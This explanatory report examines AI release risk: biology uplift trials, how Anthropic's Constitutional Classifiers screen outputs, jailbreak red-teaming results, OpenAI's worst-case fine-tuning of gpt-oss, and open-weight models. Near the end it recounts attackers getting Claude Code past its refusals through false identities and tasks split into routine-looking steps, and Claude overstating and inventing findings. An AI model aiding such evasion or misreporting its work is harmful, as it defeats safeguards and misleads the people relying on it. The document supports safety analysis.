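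A modest improvement in a model's ability can greatly increase the danger it poses. If a harmful project has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the project in about 11% of attempts. A new version that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 60%. A developer watching the older model would have seen mostly failures and might have felt reassured.

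### Brundage's objection

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as a product of its old way of thinking. It wrote that when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly, it treated existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied on X that this rewrote history. He argued that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

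The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated fears were about fake news and spam, and it expected safety concerns to "grow over time", which suggests that it saw the risk as increasing gradually. The staff Shevlane interviewed also described progress as rapid but continuing. Brundage does simplify the story a little, since OpenAI announced the step-by-step release only in May, after withholding the model for three months. OpenAI's wording also seems to have changed. Mowshowitz quotes a version of the statement in which the company "didn't release the model", while the posted text reads "initially didn't release".

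Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and otherwise meant to "just keep shipping". The statement as written is less extreme. OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and it allowed for releasing some systems only to trusted users or testing them in secure settings. It has since delayed and shelved models, as a later section describes. Still, Brundage raised an important problem. If a company treats its best-known act of caution as a mistake because nothing bad happened, it will find the next delay harder to justify, even though a successful precaution would look the same. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that a developer should use early releases partly "to figure out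 when to stop".

### What a developer can learn after release

Learning from release works when harms are common, visible and individually small, and the developer can still change who has access. Scams and influence operations fit this description fairly well. In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). People were still harmed, but each case could help OpenAI spot the next. The company has come to manage these risks while its models are in use. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the company stopped classing mass manipulation and disinformation, the fears that had led it to withhold GPT-2, as a critical risk.

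A launch without incident is almost no evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes such as biological attacks. If a million people use a model and none of them causes a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three per million users. Among 100 million similar users, that would still allow up to about 300 catastrophes. Developers would learn little about the risk until a disaster happened, so they have to rely on tests before release, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.

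Developers also have little chance to learn from a release they cannot reverse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own computers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch. After the leak, the company could discover misuse but could not take the model away from the people responsible.

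A release can also push rivals to hurry, and a developer cannot undo that by changing its own product. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up the race, according to the safety report it published with the model. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, while its rivals were still responding to ChatGPT.

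## Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers that block help with biological weapons, as well as tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's policy called for these protections once a model crossed a capability threshold, but the company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

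### Protection without proof

A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A basic STEM background is roughly an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), writing that it had concluded its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was well below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when the model launched, and it noted that such evaluations take longer as models approach the threshold.

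*Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic's policy applies the higher standard both to models that reach the threshold and to those the company cannot yet show to be far enough below it. This is roughly the opposite of the burden of proof that Miles Brundage had accused OpenAI of adopting two months earlier. Anthropic also had practical reasons for activating the protections. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal. It kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

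The decision also suited Anthropic commercially. It could launch its best model by acting as though the answer were yes, whereas settling the question first would have delayed the launch for an unknown time.

At first Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to block a single fact that any encyclopedia contains. It expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Anthropic acknowledges that this offers less protection against someone who needs only a little help. It also added more than 100 security controls, because a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any classifiers.

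### Uplift in written plans

Whether Opus 4 warranted this caution depends on how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. Multiple-choice tests have become a poor measure of this, because models soon approached perfect scores on most of the public ones covering risky biology, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Trials that compare people with and without a model are more informative.

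The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises Anthropic's trial for Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. But according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, Anthropic found that its new models made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

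A second trial, described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), tested whether a jailbreak restores the help that safeguards block. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience split into three equal groups and spent up to 16 hours writing a plan to acquire a virus. The group with an unrestricted model did significantly better than the group with only internet search. The third group, which had a guarded model and a working jailbreak, did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model's answers much worse, but warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

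With eight or ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can noticeably shift the average, so these trials are better evidence that uplift exists than of how large it is. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the computer-based trial mentioned earlier, which was run for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did longer tasks at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Access to several companies' models raised accuracy 4.16-fold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, though the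 experts had just 15 to 30 minutes a question. Two other results are more worrying. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more. And 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the models' safeguards.

### Uplift in the laboratory

A good plan is useless to someone who cannot carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the study of 153 novices mentioned earlier, was the largest trial of hands-on work when it was published. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic had said it was sponsoring such a study.

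None of the participants had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included Opus 4, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, without a teacher or written instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

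Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

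Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a significant effect if models doubled the odds of success. The result is therefore strong evidence against a fivefold effect but very weak evidence against a 1.5-fold one.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

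A likely explanation for the disagreement is that a language model can produce all of a written plan, but laboratory work also takes steady hands and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The age of the models cannot explain the disagreement, since people in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4 too.

Scoring also matters, because a grader can give partial credit for a plan that gets most steps right, while the main laboratory measure counted only complete success. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, their results were closer to those of the written trials. More of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

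A wrong detail may also lose a written plan only a mark or two but ruin several days' work in the laboratory, and a novice often cannot tell which of a model's answers is wrong. The participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. The internet group also had eight weeks to catch up by trial and error, compared with two days in Anthropic's trial.

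Neither kind of trial covers a whole attack. Written trials leave out laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues did not test buying materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the separate steps together. Their results suggest that models did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025. But hands-on skill may become less of a barrier. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which instructions written by an OpenAI model correctly ran a laboratory robot.

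In May 2025 Anthropic had strong results from written tests but almost none from the laboratory. Its only hands-on trial, in 2024, had eight participants and found no uplift, but even those with only the internet did surprisingly well. It was reasonable to take precautions on that evidence, though how reasonable also depends on the burden they imposed. The laboratory results of 2026 do not show that the precautions were unnecessary.

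### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The main safeguard that Anthropic added is a set of classifiers that it calls Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or constitution, from which it trains them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method a few months before Opus 4:

1. **Rules.** Staff write a list, in ordinary language, of what the model may and may not help with. A recipe for mustard is allowed and a recipe for mustard gas is not. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because without them the classifier would block ordinary chemistry.
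2. **Synthetic examples.** A model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers in every category. Software then translates and rewords them, and another model adds examples in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply harmless requests.
3. **Training.** Anthropic trains two smaller language models on these examples, one to judge requests and the other to judge answers.
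4. **Screening.** The first classifier reads the request. If it raises no objection, Claude starts to answer and the second classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. When it passes a cut-off, the answer stops.

If the cut-off is 0.5 and the scores after four successive words are 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.61, the user sees the answer stop at the fourth word. Scoring the answer after each word means that users do not have to wait for a check on the finished answer.

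The method is easy to update. If Anthropic becomes worried about a new kind of weapon, its staff can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. When someone reports a jailbreak, they can also generate thousands of variations on it to train a new classifier. In one test described in Anthropic's safeguards report, a classifier built this way in less than an hour reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

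### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but the prototype was almost unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on questions about chemical weapons. Claude alone blocked 14% of a large set of computer-generated jailbreaks, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic noted in the accompanying blog post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that this rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, a substantial cost for a company whose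 largest expense is computing.

Anthropic then opened a test to the public for a week. In it, 339 people got past the classifiers on at least the first of eight questions. Four of them got past the classifiers on all eight, which took each of them at least 33 hours, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak.

A cheaper design followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, save money by giving most conversations only a very cheap check. As Claude writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. A probe, which is a simple formula, takes those numbers and calculates a score:

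score = *w · a + b*

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers, *w* is a list of weights, learned in training, that set how much each number counts, and *b* is a constant. A positive score suggests harm. The probe takes almost no extra compute because Claude has already produced the numbers in *a*.

If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, which uses more compute, reads the request and the answer together. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe gives 2, which suggests harm, and the classifier gives −3, which suggests no harm, the total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off at zero, the user would get an answer. The threshold for triggering the second check can be low because a flagged exchange is examined more closely before the system decides whether to refuse.

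| Version | Result against attacks | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Practical version, early 2025 | Blocked over 95% of generated jailbreaks | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Opus 4 launch version, May 2025 | Blocked 99.7% of 10,000 disguised biology questions | "A narrow range of traffic" | "Moderate" |
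| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

The attacks differed between versions, so the results are not directly comparable. The launch version scored 99.7% against disguises that Anthropic already knew about, and a new disguise might get through more often.

In a like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's new classifier design refused 0.050% of traffic and the older one 0.073%, a fall of about a third. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic advertised an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures were not like for like. Two intermediate designs refused even less, just under 0.04%, but needed much more computing. The new design's larger improvement is that it needs only about one twenty-ninth of the computing that the older one did.

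Even good classifiers sometimes fail, and Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that could still mean 9 to 18 days of access. Anthropic argues that such jailbreaks usually make the model less capable and that a novice needs steady help. This is plausible, but a patient attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak works.

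### What the classifiers cost biologists

Out of a million requests to Claude, the probe in the 2026 design would send about 55,000 to the second classifier, which would let nearly all of them through. The system would refuse about 500. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would have refused 3,800, and the prototype would have refused 440,000. A few of the 500 requests may come from people with bad intentions, but almost all of the refusals are probably mistakes, since very few people are trying to make a biological weapon.

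A rate of 500 mistaken refusals per million requests is negligible for most users, but it affects biologists more. Requests for a poem or a spreadsheet formula are unlikely to trigger a classifier for biological weapons. If 10,000 of the million requests were about biology and all 500 refusals fell among them, one biology request in 20 would be refused. A researcher who asked 40 such questions a week would be blocked twice a week on average.

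The available evidence suggests that this concentration is real:

- When Anthropic tested retraining against new jailbreaks, wrongly blocked answers on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that more harmless examples in training could probably reverse the rise.
- Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with. Part of the saving in cost may therefore fall on scientists.
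- Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, put 73 harmless science questions to Claude Opus 4.5, which wrongly blocked three. They concerned storing protein samples and growing bacteria, both routine in biology. This was a small test by one person.

Anthropic's remedy is a form of trusted access. It exempts some users from certain classifier blocks after staff manually check that their organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on. Anthropic requires basic security partly because someone could steal an exempt customer's account.

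The arrangement probably works best for pharmaceutical companies and large universities, since Anthropic described it in 2025 as open to organisations with which it had an established relationship. A student, or a scientist at a small institute in a poor country, may find it hard to qualify, yet a knowledgeable assistant could be most useful to such people. It would help if Anthropic published how often it blocks biology questions, because a rate across all traffic hides most of the burden on people with legitimate biology questions.

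### Other developers and the user who goes elsewhere

In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compared the safeguards of one leading model from each of four developers. The researchers tested the models against 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with experts' help. The jailbreaks were designed to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these fields.

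None of the jailbreaks was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, 2% to 6% of the random jailbreaks and 46% to 77% of the expert-guided ones were universal. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models.

Protection also varied by field within the same model. Expert-guided testing found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the previous version of Grok and none in Grok 4.5, although the newer model was no better in the other fields. The gap between companies is therefore probably narrower for biological weapons than in the totals. Grok's improvement in biology also shows that a developer can improve quickly in a field it decides to work on.

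A clean result does not prove that a model is safe. The testers drew from more than 100 million combinations, and even if none of 1,000 random attempts works, about 300,000 of those combinations could still work. The testers also left out more sophisticated methods that adapt to each model. FAR.AI had previously tested Anthropic's classifiers for the company, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the comparison. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released newer models since July.

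With the results, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of a listed set of common jailbreaks reliably gets help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI stresses that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. A model that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. Developers therefore have little scientific excuse for failing, and if screening can use as little as 1% of computing, they have little financial excuse either.

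Differences between companies' safeguards matter because a blocked user can try another chatbot. Suppose three of four equally capable models each stop 99% of dangerous requests and the fourth stops none. Someone who tries all four is certain to get help, even if the first three improve to 99.9%. If the fourth began to stop 90%, the chance of getting help from at least one model would fall to about 13%, provided the models' mistakes were unrelated. Extra spending on safeguards would therefore do the most good at the company with the weakest ones, though that company may also be the least willing to spend more.

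Real models are not equally capable, so Anthropic's safeguards still achieve something even if other developers don't match them. A user they block may have to settle for a weaker model that gives worse help, and each new attempt is another chance for someone to notice. This benefit shrinks as rivals catch up, and further when they publish models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A company with strict safeguards also pays for the classifiers and may lose frustrated biologists to a competitor.

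Anthropic has so far accepted that cost. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, it made several ambitious safety measures depend on what its competitors do, but said it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections regardless.

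## OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Anthropic can retrain a classifier within an hour of learning about a jailbreak because it controls how people reach Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before releasing them, it tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make the larger model.

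### What a developer gives up

Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute adds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer withdraw the model or repair its safeguards when people find weaknesses. Deleting the official download would not help, because anyone with a copy can make more.

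Companies that build products on an open model have to put such protections back themselves. OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the new models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of its hosted models, but were worse at keeping to a company's instructions when a user contradicted them. A business that offers gpt-oss to its customers can train it further to fix this, but a criminal has no reason to do so.

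### How dangerous could an adversary make it?

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal rates describe only the model as released, which a determined attacker would alter. They therefore altered the model themselves, as an attacker would, and published the test results but not the altered models.

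The team imagined an adversary who has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no harmful requests, which did not make it less capable. They then trained separate copies to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. Because they used OpenAI's own best methods, most real attackers would probably do worse.

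OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a leading hosted model that it had judged below "High", the capability threshold at which its frontier safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was close to what current models could do. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

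### Results in biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's four main biology tests gave these results for the altered model:

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the open models |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, level with Kimi K2 |
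| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts, above the open models |

Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and did worse on the other three tests. In separate tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek. These results are less reassuring than OpenAI's, although SecureBio still judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

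The hacking results were weaker. The team trained a copy on 264 puzzles from hacking contests, and its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. Neither it nor o3 completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks. The model failed because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and stopped too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code in private might tolerate that many failures, but the same number on a live system would probably attract attention.

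These are failures of general competence, which every developer is trying to improve. A later open model could therefore be much better at hacking without anyone training it to hack.

### How far the evidence supported release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

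Trying to build the most dangerous version of a model is a far better test than counting refusals. It can still miss the worst case, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. But they also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated what gpt-oss added.

OpenAI allowed outsiders a limited review of the method. METR (2025) reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of METR's report. METR made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be achievable in 14 working days, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise.

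METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not reveal which scores would count as High, though the company said it had set thresholds for biology in advance. This omission is serious because o3 had already passed the expert score on three of four biology tests. It fell short on the fourth, which involved finding errors in published procedures, and on the new test with unpublished procedures. The argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3 therefore depends heavily on one kind of skill and on a threshold that outsiders cannot check.

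METR also pointed out that the study didn't consider how a biology start-up with more resources than the imagined adversary might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the new model, which someone else could then misuse.

### How small steps add up

Comparing a new model with the best open model already available is a sensible way to judge marginal risk, but the baseline rises as developers release better models. OpenAI's study began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little relied partly on them.

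Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much a model helps with a dangerous project, and a model needs strong safeguards once it reaches 50. The best open model scores 40. Each developer follows a rule that a new open model may beat the best existing one by no more than 3 points. Four releases follow, scoring 43, 46, 49 and 52. Each obeys the rule, but together they raise the top score among open models by 12 points and take it past 50.

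A fixed limit of 50 would have stopped the fourth release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of sequence and recommend assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI assessed both, using its High threshold as the fixed limit.

But a fixed limit applies only to the developers who accept it. If a fifth developer with no such limit publishes a model that scores 58, the blocked model is now 6 points below the best one available, and holding it back would protect few people. If every developer reasons this way, however, the least careful one sets the limit for all of them. A later section discusses this problem in companies' safety policies.

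A model with a lower score could also still add risk, because an attacker might prefer it if it is easier to run or retrain, or if it gives false answers less often. Marginal risk is a good argument for releasing a model that is well below the danger level, but not for releasing one that crosses it.

### The case for publishing weights

Businesses that want open weights usually say they want control. Amazon (2026) said customers had told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI", because they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Customers also benefit because the developer cannot later change or withdraw a model they depend on, but the developer's loss of control is also what makes the release risky.

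Open weights also help research. OpenAI deliberately did not train gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights.

Competition lowers prices, which would benefit attackers too. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices.

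The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open models in the summer of 2026 to fight off an attack by OpenAI agents. A security team with its own copy of an open model can study an attack without sending evidence to another company or worrying that a hosted model will refuse to examine malicious code.

Supporters also see open weights as protection against a few companies controlling AI. How well this works depends on who can run the models. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have. Amazon released a much larger open model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Its smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, gives the price of a suitable server as $400,000 to $500,000. Models of that size spread power mainly to other companies, universities and governments, and to people who rent computing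 from them, which is still a much larger group than the leading developers.

### Open models in late 2026

Amazon compared Ergo with two other recent open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It ran these tests itself, and the scores are percentages:

| Model | Weights | Amazon's private software tasks | DeepSWE, a public coding test | Terminal-Bench Science |
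|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 39.4 | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 78.7 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 71.3 | 61.2 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro led on the public coding test but scored about half as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on the science tasks. Any single figure for the gap between open and closed models is therefore misleading. On Amazon's private tasks, Ergo did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April, and worse than GPT-6 Astra, from September, which puts it between three and eight months behind.

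Government testers have found similar gaps. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. It later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In July, AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI did not assume that open models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April.

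The best-documented safety test of a recent open model came from UK AISI and CAISI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model in July 2026, and the two agencies tested it before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

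The network had no active defenders, but the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly protected businesses by itself once given initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights. A year earlier, the altered gpt-oss had not completed any simulated attack without hints. The comparison is rough because the networks were different. Still, a developer using Kimi K3 as its baseline could justify releasing a far more dangerous model than OpenAI could in 2025.

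Moonshot was more cautious with Kimi K3.1 Pro that October. It said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Amazon promoted Ergo for its coding, speed and low cost. Coding scores don't measure how dangerous an adversary could make Ergo or Mistral Large 4, but they can help testers decide where to look for risks. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's software tasks, and AISI had counted GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. That is a strong reason to give Ergo a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

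### Protections built into the weights

Developers of open models can still build protections into the model before release. Refusal training is the easiest to undo. Filtering the training data looks more promising, because undoing refusals does not give the model knowledge it never learned.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which scored similarly on general tests but had kept the full biology data. They removed the refusals from both models. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had little effect. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, since half the biology data remained and the two models differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible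 benefit in the result, since attackers might gain little by putting the missing data back.

Filtering a whole subject has limits too. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained the model further on such viruses and restored a modest part of the ability that the filtering was meant to prevent. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because an attacker would need the data and the skill to use them.

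*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot used a similar approach for that model, cutting hacking data before it released the weights. This may be harder to do for hacking than for biology, because finding a flaw in software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and coding is one of the main things Moonshot's customers want. OpenAI's test also suggests that a lack of general competence held open models back in 2025 more than a lack of specialist knowledge did.

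Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach High if progress continues. They think safe releases will then need both new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for particular tasks, and better public defences against biological and computer attacks.

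## The espionage campaign that used Claude, and what developers' monitoring finds

A developer can see how people use a model it hosts, but not what they do with weights it has published. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It described the case that November in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

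### The campaign of September 2025

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations. It said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible.

The group built a system that directed many simultaneous copies of Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software. A person chose each target. Claude then examined the target's computers, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. At certain points it waited for a person to approve the next stage. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four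 hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

Only a "handful" of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For instance, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers were able to start their campaign by lying about who they were and splitting the job into tasks that each looked like routine security testing. They kept it up for so long that Anthropic's systems eventually detected it.

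Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, and closed the accounts involved as it found them. It warned affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and passed information to the authorities and other companies. It also improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and started building tools to detect automated attacks sooner. The attackers had already broken into some organisations before Anthropic took these steps.

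### Doubts about the evidence

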